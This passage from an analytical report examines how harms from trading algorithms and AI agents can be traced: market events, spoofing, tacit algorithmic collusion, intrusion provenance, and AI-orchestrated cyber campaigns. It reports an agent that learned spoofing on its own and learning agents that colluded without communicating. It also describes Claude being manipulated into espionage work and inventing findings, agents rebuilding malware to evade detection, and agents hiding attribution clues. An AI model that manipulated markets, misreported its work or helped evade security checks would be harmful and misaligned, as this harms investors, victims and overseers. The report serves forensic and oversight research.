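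The algorithm fields seem likely to remain for now. ESMA considered revising the standards that contain them but proposed no changes in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends merging several reporting systems into one in the longer term. Until then, it lists fields that supervisors should stop prioritizing, such as the short-sale indicator, but neither algorithm field (57 or 59) is on the list. In 2025, the EU extended the same idea to crypto-asset service providers, which must record the person or algorithm that made an investment decision, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025). A new UK regime that starts on April 3, 2028 will let trading venues record in some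 cases that a human made a decision without saying who, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026).

### Event studies

An event study tests whether a share price moved unusually after some piece of news. The investigator first uses past data, often from about a year of trading, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the part of the actual return that this relationship doesn't predict:

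- Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average return on days when the market is flat. Suppose the battery maker's α is 0 and its β is 1.2. On the day of a false report, the market falls by 1% and the share falls by 4.2%. The market's fall predicts a drop of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3%.

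A 3% fall is stronger evidence that the report did damage if the share moves little on ordinary days. Suppose the share's unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 2%, so the fall is 1.5 standard deviations. If the movements follow a normal distribution, an unexplained rise or fall of at least 3% happens on about 13% of days, or 34 days in a trading year. Statisticians usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, which here means a movement of at least 3.9%, so by that standard the fall can't be distinguished from noise.

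The report may still have lowered the price, because the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a fall of 6.9% to a rise of 0.9%. If such a report lowered the price by 3%, a test on one company would detect the effect only about a third of the time. Alon Brav and J.B. Heaton criticised American courts on this point in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (2015), because a judge may treat a weak test's failure to find an effect as evidence that there was none.

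An investigator can make the test more sensitive by using a shorter period. If the share's unexplained movement builds up evenly over the 390 minutes of an American trading day, its standard deviation over five minutes is 2% × √(5/390), or about 0.23%. A 3% fall within five minutes of the report would be about 13 standard deviations, far too large for ordinary noise. The investigator must choose the period before looking at the prices, because almost any share has moved sharply within some five-minute period in its history.

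Combining similar events also helps. If one operator posted false reports about 25 companies on different days and their shares fell by an average of 3%, the standard deviation of that average would be 2%/√25, or 0.4%. The average fall would be 7.5 standard deviations. This would be strong evidence that the operator's reports lower share prices in general, but it wouldn't prove that the report about the battery maker lowered that company's share price.

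Some market moves can be traced to their cause with hardly any statistics. In August 2000 a 23-year-old named Mark Jakob sent out a fake press release saying that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. The share price fell by more than half in 16 minutes, then recovered most of the loss once the company denied the story. The recovery is almost as good evidence as the fall that the release moved the price. The price data couldn't show who wrote the release, but the FBI traced it to Jakob and arrested him within a week.

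Event studies attribute a price movement to news rather than to particular sellers. If a false report lowered an asset's price by a fifth, an event study could show that effect without showing what any firm's agent contributed. The method also compares the asset with the rest of the market, so it helps little when the whole market falls at once.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices were already down about 4% on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, as investors worried about Greece's debts. They then fell another 5% or 6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated for nearly five months and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

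Their account begins at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Press reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time had passed.

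The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. By 2:41 these firms were selling too. Their rapid trading with one another raised the volume, and the fund company's algorithm responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By then, buyers' orders on the exchange had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level.

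At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' automated systems had paused because of the sudden price movements, leaving so few real bids and offers that some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

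The regulators put the large sale at the start of the chain of events. CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed this the day after the report came out, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. But volume is a poor measure of pressure on a price, because the high-frequency traders' purchases and sales, 27,000 contracts in all, almost cancelled out, while the fund company only sold.

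The regulators could also compare the sale with one on an earlier day, when the same company took more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using some manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account. On May 6, the sale took about 20 minutes. The comparison suggests that the speed of the sale mattered, although traders were also more nervous that day.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues studied the role of high-frequency traders in the crash of May 6, 2010. They had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, which showed the accounts that bought and sold. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and found that these traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. In an earlier draft, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had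 not triggered the crash, but that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile.

The two findings are consistent, because a program can behave as usual and still make a crash worse. An overseer who looks only for unusual behaviour could miss the agents whose ordinary behaviour worsened the crash most.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, at the request of the United States. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London. American authorities alleged that on May 6 his software had kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million just above the market price to make other traders expect a fall. At times these orders made up more than a fifth of all sell orders for E-minis. The software changed them more than 19,000 times to keep them from executing, and then cancelled them.

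The CFTC said that Sarao had contributed to an imbalance of orders that was one of the conditions behind the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. His plea didn't establish that he caused the crash, since neither offence requires that. It is also harder to attribute the crash to him because he switched off the software at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on many other days without a crash.

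*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, examined the whole order book to the millisecond, including orders that never executed. It concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' original explanation was consistent with the data. The paper also includes a simulation in which a large sale in a thin market produces a similar crash.

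Other researchers looked for the cause in the state of the market before 2:32. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) argued that VPIN, their measure of one-sided trading, had been rising for hours, so the firms that normally supply bids and offers were ready to withdraw. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked after the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that traders who normally keep E-mini prices in line with those of a fund tracking the same index stopped doing so shortly before the collapse, which left E-mini sellers without buyers from the other market.

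### Why the records didn't settle the cause

Investigators knew who had sold what to whom for nearly every contract, but they still disagreed, partly because trade records omit orders that never execute. Sarao's method depended on such orders, so nobody could have found it in those records. Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which includes cancelled orders. But the CAT covers shares and options, not futures such as E-minis. If the same crash happened today, the CAT would not include the fund company's sale, and the SEC would have to combine CAT data with the futures exchange's records.

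The larger difficulty is that records cannot show how thousands of accounts would have traded without the fund company's sale. High-frequency traders might have bought instead of selling, or another large order might have set off the same spiral ten minutes later. Simulating these alternatives requires assuming how traders respond to prices, which is itself in dispute.

The crash may have required both a thin market and a fast sale. Each would then pass the but-for test, and choosing one as "the" cause would be a judgement about which was abnormal. Sarao's orders could have made the market slightly thinner without affecting whether it crashed. Investigators had only one flash crash of this kind to study, so they couldn't average over many events, as they can with false reports.

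The best-supported conclusion is that a fast sale, made without regard to price, hit an unusually fragile market and that other algorithms' reactions deepened the fall. The evidence that Sarao contributed to the fall is much weaker.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Its system was supposed to fill 212 customer orders but made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight announced the next day that newly installed software had caused the loss, and the SEC described the fault in detail in an October 2013 order.

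Knight's staff had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. The new code reused a flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and it was still on the eighth server. When orders with the flag arrived there, Power Peg sent order after order to the market. In 2005, a programmer had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg kept sending orders even after enough trades had been completed.

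The seven updated servers handled the same kind of orders without trouble, which showed what would have happened with the right code. Knight's staff then accidentally reproduced the fault on those servers when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code. This activated Power Peg there too and made the losses worse.

Knight had all the important evidence, which was its code, its servers and its customers' orders. It needed to explain only why its own system had sent too many orders, and didn't have to predict how anyone else would have traded.

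Knight's effect on share prices was a separate question, but it was easier to answer than usual. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. No news explained such large moves in so many unrelated companies, so Knight's orders are the obvious cause.

A faulty AI agent could be harder to diagnose, even within one firm, because its actions can vary from run to run, whereas Power Peg would have made the same mistake every time. A comparison like the one with the seven servers would still be useful. If a firm introduces a new model on only a few of its agents at first, it can quickly see whether they behave differently from those still using the old one.

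### Spoofing

Sarao's offence, spoofing, is placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Suppose buyers are offering $40.00 for the battery maker's shares and sellers are asking $40.02. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places a small order to buy at $39.98, then several orders to sell a total of 50,000 shares just above $40.02. Other traders see the apparent rush to sell, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. One of them sells to the spoofer at $39.98, and the spoofer cancels the sell orders a fraction of a second later.

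A single cancelled order doesn't prove spoofing, since honest trading firms cancel most of their orders as prices change. Investigators look for a pattern that repeats hundreds of times, in which large orders sit on the opposite side from small ones, almost never execute, and are cancelled as soon as a small order executes. That timing suggests the trader cancelled because the small order had succeeded, rather than because the market had moved. Regulators need records of cancelled orders as well as trades to see this pattern, so the SEC uses the CAT. The SEC's older system of data requests, electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades.

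American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In 2015, the futures trader Michael Coscia became the first person criminally convicted under that law. Prosecutors proved his intent using his order patterns and testimony from the programmer who wrote his software. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders executed, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys.

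An agent that learns to trade by trial and error may learn to spoof without being instructed to. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd put a learning agent in a simulated share market and rewarded it only for profit. The agent discovered spoofing on its own because it was the most profitable strategy available. Byrd then added a program that recognised spoofing and reduced the agent's reward for it. The agent stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one.

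If the first version of this agent traded in a real market, its orders could look just like Coscia's. But a prosecutor would find no programmer who had built a decoy and no message from the operator asking for one. The operator might truthfully say that the only instruction was to make money. The prosecutor could instead look for evidence that the operator later learned of the pattern. If the exchange had warned the operator and the operator left the agent running, the operator's intent would be easier to prove for trades made after the warning.

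Investigators can also test what the large orders were for without attributing human intentions to software. They could run the agent in a simulated market where other traders ignore orders that haven't executed. If the agent uses large orders to buy or sell, it should keep placing them. If it stops, the orders were probably useful to it only because they misled other traders. This would be good evidence about the agent, but not about what its operator knew.

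Some laws depend less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose penalties without proving intent to mislead. Such a rule is easier to apply to a learning system because regulators can prove most of a case from the order records.

The same problem could arise with conduct that has larger effects than spoofing. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely.

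### Collusion without communication

Several agents can also distort a price together even when no single agent's orders look suspicious. Suppose two agents know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | Agent 1 buys | Agent 2 buys | Price rises by | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
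| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only agent 2 holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both agents earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more if it alone stopped holding back. Human traders would normally need an agreement, or at least an understanding, to stay at 3,000 each. The people who sell to them lose out, and the price ends up further from what the share is worth.

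Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied whether algorithms could reach this outcome by themselves in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which a few informed traders know something about an asset's value, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker helps set the price. The informed traders used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it after seeing the profit. The informed traders couldn't message one another and weren't programmed to cooperate.

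Dou and colleagues found that, after long training, the algorithms traded less aggressively and earned higher profits than competing traders would. This happened in two ways, depending on market conditions.

When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned to punish each other for trading aggressively. Each limited its trading as long as the price stayed in its expected range. An unusually large price movement suggested that one algorithm had traded aggressively, and the others responded by doing the same, which wiped out what it had gained. The threat of this response kept them all trading less.

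When there was a lot of random trading, price movements revealed little about what the other algorithms had done, so punishment couldn't work. The algorithms still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost a lot of money through bad luck, the algorithm gave it a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score stayed low even though the trade was profitable on average. If a trade got a high score through good luck, the algorithm kept making it and soon corrected the score. All the algorithms learned this way, so they all became too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

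In these simulations, simple algorithms had a very large number of rounds to learn from each other in a stable market. Real markets change faster, and agents built on language models learn differently. The results show that collusive prices can arise without an agreement, but not how often this happens in practice.

Such an outcome would be very hard to trace from order records. A regulator would see two agents each buying 3,000 shares, which is ordinary. To recognise that they bought too little, the regulator would have to know that the share was worth $12 more and how much competing traders would have bought. The regulator would also find no messages, and American price-fixing law generally requires some form of agreement.

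The regulator could learn more by experimenting on copies of the agents in a simulated market. It could force one agent to buy 4,500 shares and watch how the other responds over the following rounds. If the other agent retaliates and later returns to 3,000 shares, it has learned to punish. If it keeps trading as before, poor learning is the more likely explanation, and different training might fix it. The regulator would need both firms' software for this test, because an agent's response depends on which rival it learned to trade against.

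## Tracing intrusions and network changes

A hacker who breaks into a company's network may delete logs or plant misleading clues, whereas an exchange has little reason to falsify its record of trades. Suppose the battery maker finds that its file of suppliers' bank details has changed and a payment for lithium has gone to a stranger. The company uses an AI agent to update this file, so the culprit could be an intruder, the agent, or an intruder who tricked the agent. An investigator has to find out which program changed the file, which machine controlled that program, who operated the machine, and whether they were working for someone else.

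### From the changed file to the sponsor

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work of attributing an intrusion into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intrusion worked technically. At the operational level, investigators combine technical traces with knowledge of politics and earlier attacks to work out what kind of operation it was and profile the attacker. The strategic level covers who was responsible and why.

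Investigators are usually less certain at each successive level. A log can show which program changed the bank details, but investigators have to infer the motive. Rid and Buchanan therefore criticise the common view that a case is either solved or unsolved. The battery maker might be almost certain which program made the change, fairly confident who operated it, and only able to guess who sponsored it.

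| The investigator looks for | Typical evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The process (running program) that changed the file | The operating system's log | The process also handled thousands of other inputs |
| The machine that controlled the process | Network logs | The machine belongs to another victim |
| The operator | Rental and payment records, account names, careless mistakes | The operator used someone else's identity |
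| The sponsor | Intercepted messages, informants, the choice of targets | A government hired outsiders to hide its role |

Hackers may control an attack from a computer they have hijacked, a server they rent or one they own. The owner of a hijacked computer may know nothing about the attack, but a server rental company may have the customer's name, payment record and a list of connections.

Operators often reveal themselves through mistakes. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to switch on Tor, a service that hides a user's location, before entering a chat system that the FBI was watching. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration records to link the online name "cpyy" to a real person. An "office" folder in that person's online photo album showed military hats and a Shanghai building that the researcher identified as the headquarters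 of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing because it combines several sources.

Identifying the sponsor of an attack usually takes evidence from outside the computers involved. *Honing Cyber Attribution* notes that governments can conceal their role by delegating attacks to people who don't work for them. When American investigators looked into a series of computer break-ins at the Pentagon, NASA and other organizations in 1998, they used intercepted communications and human informants as well as digital traces. They also checked past aerial images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment. They attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few private companies could have carried out such an investigation. Still, Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that investigators have attributed much of the significant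 activity of this kind, contrary to conventional wisdom.

### Linking evidence with the Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) organises such evidence by describing each event in an intrusion with four features, drawn as the corners of a diamond: the adversary, the capability (such as malware), the infrastructure (such as servers and web addresses) and the victim. An investigator who knows one feature can use it to look for the others, which analysts call pivoting.

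In the battery maker's case, the investigator starts on the victim's network and finds an unfamiliar program that contacts a rented server. The rental company's records show that the same customer has a second server, which has been exchanging data with a shipping firm. The shipping firm's logs go back further, to a day when the attacker connected without hiding their address. The investigator could not have found that address from any single record at the battery maker.

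In this search, a rare shared feature is stronger evidence of a link than a common one. If two customers rented the same server in different months, the server could link their unrelated attacks. Rid and Buchanan note that many hackers use the same common tools, so finding one reveals little about who carried out an attack. By contrast, Duqu, a spying program, shared key parts with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. That code wasn't widely available, so researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote both. Rid and Buchanan also warn that the Diamond Model's mathematical notation may suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

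### Working backward through a provenance graph

Investigators can use a provenance graph for the first step, from the file to the process. This is a diagram of processes, files and network connections, with arrows showing which could have affected which. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes a program called BackTracker that builds such a graph from an operating system's log. The log below is based on the paper's example. File X is the file of bank details, and the investigator knows it was wrong by time 10.

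| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Process A starts process B |
| 1 | Process B writes file 1 |
| 2 | Process B writes file 2 |
| 3 | Process A reads file 0 |
| 4 | Process A starts process C |
| 5 | Process C reads file 1 |
| 6 | Process C writes file X |
| 7 | Process C reads file 2 |
| 8 | Process A starts process D |

BackTracker reads the log from the end and keeps only what could have affected file X:

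1. The events at times 8 and 7 didn't change file X, so it skips them.
2. At time 6, process C wrote file X. BackTracker adds C to the graph, and from now on only events before time 6 matter for C.
3. C read file 1 at time 5, and A started C at time 4, so file 1 and A join the graph.
4. A read file 0 at time 3, so file 0 joins too.
5. At time 2, B wrote file 2, which isn't in the graph, so BackTracker skips the event.
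6. B wrote file 1 at time 1, and A started B at time 0. B joins the graph, with an arrow from A.

The finished graph leaves out process D and file 2. Process C read file 2 only after writing file X, so file 2 can't have contributed to the change. A graph without times would have included file 2.

The graph shows what could have affected file X, not necessarily what did. King and Chen also stress that affecting something is not the same as controlling it. Process B is the obvious suspect if file 1 contained the stranger's account number, but if file 1 held only the company's logo, process C would probably have written the same bank details without it.

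King and Chen tried BackTracker on a decoy computer after an intruder altered its login program. The day's log held 1,204,166 events, and BackTracker's graph kept only 9,825 of them. Hiding files that programs had read but never changed left 1,014 events, and further filters left 28, few enough for a person to study. Some of those filters could remove a vital link, so King and Chen suggest rerunning the analysis with fewer filters if the first graph doesn't explain the attack. On a demanding workload, logging slowed the computer by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

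BackTracker has two important limitations. An intruder who takes over the core of the operating system can act without leaving a trace in the log. When data arrives from another computer, the graph stops at the network connection unless that computer's owner also keeps a log and shares it.

### Long-running processes

Timing is less help when a process runs for weeks. Suppose an employee's web browser saves a file after every 50 pages it opens, until it has opened 5,000 pages and saved 100 files. The operating system's log shows data entering the browser and files coming out, but not which page led to which file. The first file could depend on any of 50 pages, the second on any of 100, and the last on any of 5,000, so if the last file was malware, the investigator has 5,000 pages to consider. Across all 100 files there are 252,500 possible links, even if each file came from a single page.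 Researchers call this problem dependence explosion.

King and Chen found a similar problem with the file where Linux keeps a user's past commands. The shell reads this file when it starts and adds to it when it exits, so every session appears to depend on all the earlier ones. They filtered the file out.

Finer-grained recording deals with the problem more directly. King and Chen note that tracking smaller objects, such as blocks within a file, reduces false links but takes more work and may slow the computer. In 2013 Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu of Purdue University published a method that divides a long-running program into units, one for each pass through its main loop. A browser might handle one page in each pass. If it saves the malware in the same pass, the investigator has one suspect page instead of 5,000. Passes can also exchange data through the computer's memory,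 which ordinary logs don't cover, so the method has to track some of those exchanges.

### Long-running AI agents

The agent that maintains the battery maker's bank details seems to pose the same problem. It runs for months, reads hundreds of emails and changes many files. Its action log already divides the work into steps, which should help the way Lee's units do.

It helps less than one would expect because the model receives the whole record at each step, so its input at step 500 includes every earlier email. An email at step 40 might say that a supplier will change banks in the spring, and the agent might act on it months later. Almost all of the browser's 252,500 links came from poor recording, but each of an agent's earlier inputs could actually have influenced the later action, so better recording can't remove those links.

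An investigator can still shorten the list. When a record grows too long, many agents' software drops or summarises the oldest parts. If the log shows exactly what the model received at step 500, the investigator can rule out emails that had been dropped by then, unless a summary or the agent's own notes kept their contents. The company could also have the agent start a new record for each supplier, so that an email from one supplier can't affect another's bank details.

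The investigator can rerun the agent with some of the remaining inputs removed. Testing 500 emails one at a time, with 20 reruns each, would take 10,000 reruns. If a single email caused the change, the investigator could find it in about nine rounds of 20 reruns, or 180 in total, by removing half of the possible emails at once and checking whether the agent still makes the change. But if two emails were each enough to cause the change, this method would find at most one of them, and removing half the emails may change the agent's behavior for unrelated reasons.

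### Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' network. The official website went down, leaving some visitors unable to print their tickets, and Wi-Fi failed at the stadium. Security companies named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found that it resembled the tools of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

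Many Windows programs contain a hidden record of the software that developers used to build them. Somebody copied the record in Olympic Destroyer from earlier malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. The exact match seemed almost conclusive evidence of a link to Lazarus, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the rest of the program had been built with newer software than the record listed.

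This was a false flag, evidence planted to make investigators blame the wrong party. Other evidence pointed to Russia. Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, traced the attackers' infrastructure to a web address that hackers had used against American election authorities in 2016. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks.

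The possibility of forgery weakens even genuine clues. Suppose the hidden record appears in 80% of Lazarus's malware and, by coincidence, in 1% of everyone else's. An investigator who initially thought there was an even chance that Lazarus was responsible would be 99% sure after finding the record. But if one in five of the other attackers deliberately copied it, the investigator should be only 79% sure. A clue that is hard to fake is therefore stronger evidence than one that is merely distinctive. In this case, the forger changed one record but not the code it described, and investigators can look for such contradictions.

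### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

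The hackers chose the targets. Software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to Claude. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming that the work was legitimate security testing. They stepped in at a few points, such as to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

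Anthropic bases this on the pace and pattern of the activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, with several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human. Speed alone would show only that software was at work, but Anthropic also had access to Claude's side of the operation, which is much better evidence than an outsider could get by measuring response times.

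The 80–90% figure is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't define what it counted. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Measured by time, the person did between 1% and 14% of the work. But the approval was still a cause of the break-in under the but-for test, because Claude needed it to continue.

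Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. An investigator who relied on Claude's reports to the hackers could count break-ins that never happened, and would need the victims' logs to correct the count.

Anthropic published very little that outsiders could check. Its 2025 account names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could search for on their own networks. It also gives no grounds for blaming China. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation.

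The criticism is strongest about the sponsor. Anthropic is well placed to know what Claude did, but a record of Claude's actions doesn't normally show who employs the person giving the instructions. The company also sees only the use of its own models, so it could have missed work the hackers did elsewhere. There can be good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting victims and investigators' methods, but Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an attribution more credible and helps others improve it.

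Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further by including snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to a news story carried by WDBO. In one case, Anthropic found that a group had changed network settings at three or more hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to send guests' traffic to the group's own servers. Microsoft had reported on the same method in July, which gives the case outside support.

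### Clues that an agent can hide

Investigators have often used attackers' working hours to locate them. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the hackers' malware checked for instructions only during office hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. Language is another common clue. That year, Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto. Rid and Buchanan considered both kinds of clue useful but easy to fake.

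An AI agent can remove these clues even when no one is trying to deceive investigators. It can work all night and write code and comments in whatever language it is told to use. Similar coding style is also weaker evidence that two programs share an author, because thousands of customers use the same model. An attacker who does want to deceive investigators could ask an agent to imitate another group's style throughout a program, which would avoid the kind of contradiction that exposed Olympic Destroyer.

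Investigators can also infer less from an attack's sophistication, which they used to treat as a sign of government involvement. Anthropic's September report describes a workflow that found more than a dozen possible zero-days, or previously unknown security flaws, in a month. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, two Chinese undergraduates ran the operation. Anthropic also concluded from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 that its high-risk users now differ from the rest in how well they coordinate AI systems, not in technical skill.

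Skill can still narrow the list of suspects when an attack needs something a model can't supply. Stuxnet's makers needed secret details of Iran's equipment and probably centrifuges to test the malware on, neither of which a student with an excellent model would have.

AI agents can also make lists of known malware outdated. Security software often recognises a malicious program by its digest, which changes whenever the program changes. The group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks used agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it, so investigators could no longer link its attacks by matching digests alone.

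They could still infer what the group wanted from its targets, because a group has to attack its real targets even if it attacks other organisations to disguise its interests. Anthropic found more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and a strong interest in military drones. It links the group to Russian state espionage based on these targets, the group's methods and a Russian-speaking operator, and says this is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group.

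Providers' records could replace some of the lost clues. A provider may have the instructions the operator wrote in their own language, the payment details and the times when a person stepped in. In a campaign like the one in 2025, the attacks might run all night while the approvals arrive only during office hours. Investigators would need the provider's cooperation, and the attacker could avoid leaving these records by using an open-weight model.

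The owner of an account used in an attack may be another victim. Anthropic describes how criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anyone who looked only at the account would have blamed the key's owner. But people who direct agents still make careless mistakes. One French-speaking member of the same network exposed their own server's address and several of their passwords.

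### The Binance theft

The attackers supplied the AI agent in the 2025 campaign, whereas the thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, took control of one of the victim's AI tools.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallet systems downloaded malicious software after clicking an advertisement. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned what the engineer's job was. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and set an "assignment" that infected the second engineer's work computer. On October 20 they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third. On October 29 they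 launched the theft from the third engineer's computer, using the first engineer's credentials. Most of the known transfers left Binance within about four minutes.

Nearly every record along this route would have pointed to an innocent person. The credentials belonged to one engineer, the computer belonged to another, and the request to the AI tool came from a third engineer's computer. Binance operated the tool, so an agent identifier would have identified Binance. Investigators could correct these misattributions only by tracing the intrusion back to the fake interview the month before, and they needed records from June to include the first infection.

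Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the attack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reuse of credentials, didn't require an AI model. This doesn't settle whether the tool made a difference. The hackers had infected the first engineer's computer in June without it, so they might have found another way back in. But Binance had caught that infection, and an attack through a trusted internal tool may have been harder to notice. It's unclear from Binance's public account whether the tool carried out the attack or only gave the hackers access to the other computers.

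The tool's log could show this if it kept each user's requests separate. A tool that many engineers share is another long-running process, so a coarse provenance graph would connect every engineer's computer to every other through it. The route from the second engineer's computer to the other two would be one of hundreds. If the log linked each action to the request that prompted it, an investigator could pick out the hackers' route and see what they had asked the tool to do.

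Attribution to a sponsor was much faster than for Olympic Destroyer. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that the FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft. The FBI linked the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a long-running North Korean campaign of cryptocurrency theft. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, adds that the FBI published a list of the addresses holding the stolen funds. The thieves were moving the money in thousands of apparently automated transactions.

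Exchanges could freeze the stolen money using only the addresses, without knowing who the thieves were. By November 12, cryptocurrency platforms had frozen $2.7 billion, about two fifths of the total stolen. The Justice Department had obtained court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

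## Measuring the social effects of AI agents

An AI agent's influence on people's opinions can be harder to measure than the effects of a network break-in, which leaves behind a changed file or an empty account. An agent that tries to change people's minds may leave only its posts, which don't show whether anyone believed them.

Suppose the battery maker wants to build a second plant, and the region's voters have to approve it in a referendum. An opponent runs agents that post in local online groups, warning that the plant will poison the drinking water. Voters reject the plant by 51% to 49%. The company blames the agents' posts for the result. It can prove that the agents wrote 50,000 posts and that the platform displayed them two million times.

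The company has shown that agents posted and that the posts reached people's screens, but not that the posts changed what anyone believed or did. Two million displays could mean that 200,000 people saw ten posts each, or that 2,000 people saw a thousand each. If most of those people already opposed the plant, the posts may not have changed any votes. To blame the agents for the result, the company would need evidence that at least 1% of voters switched from yes to no because of the posts.

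### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

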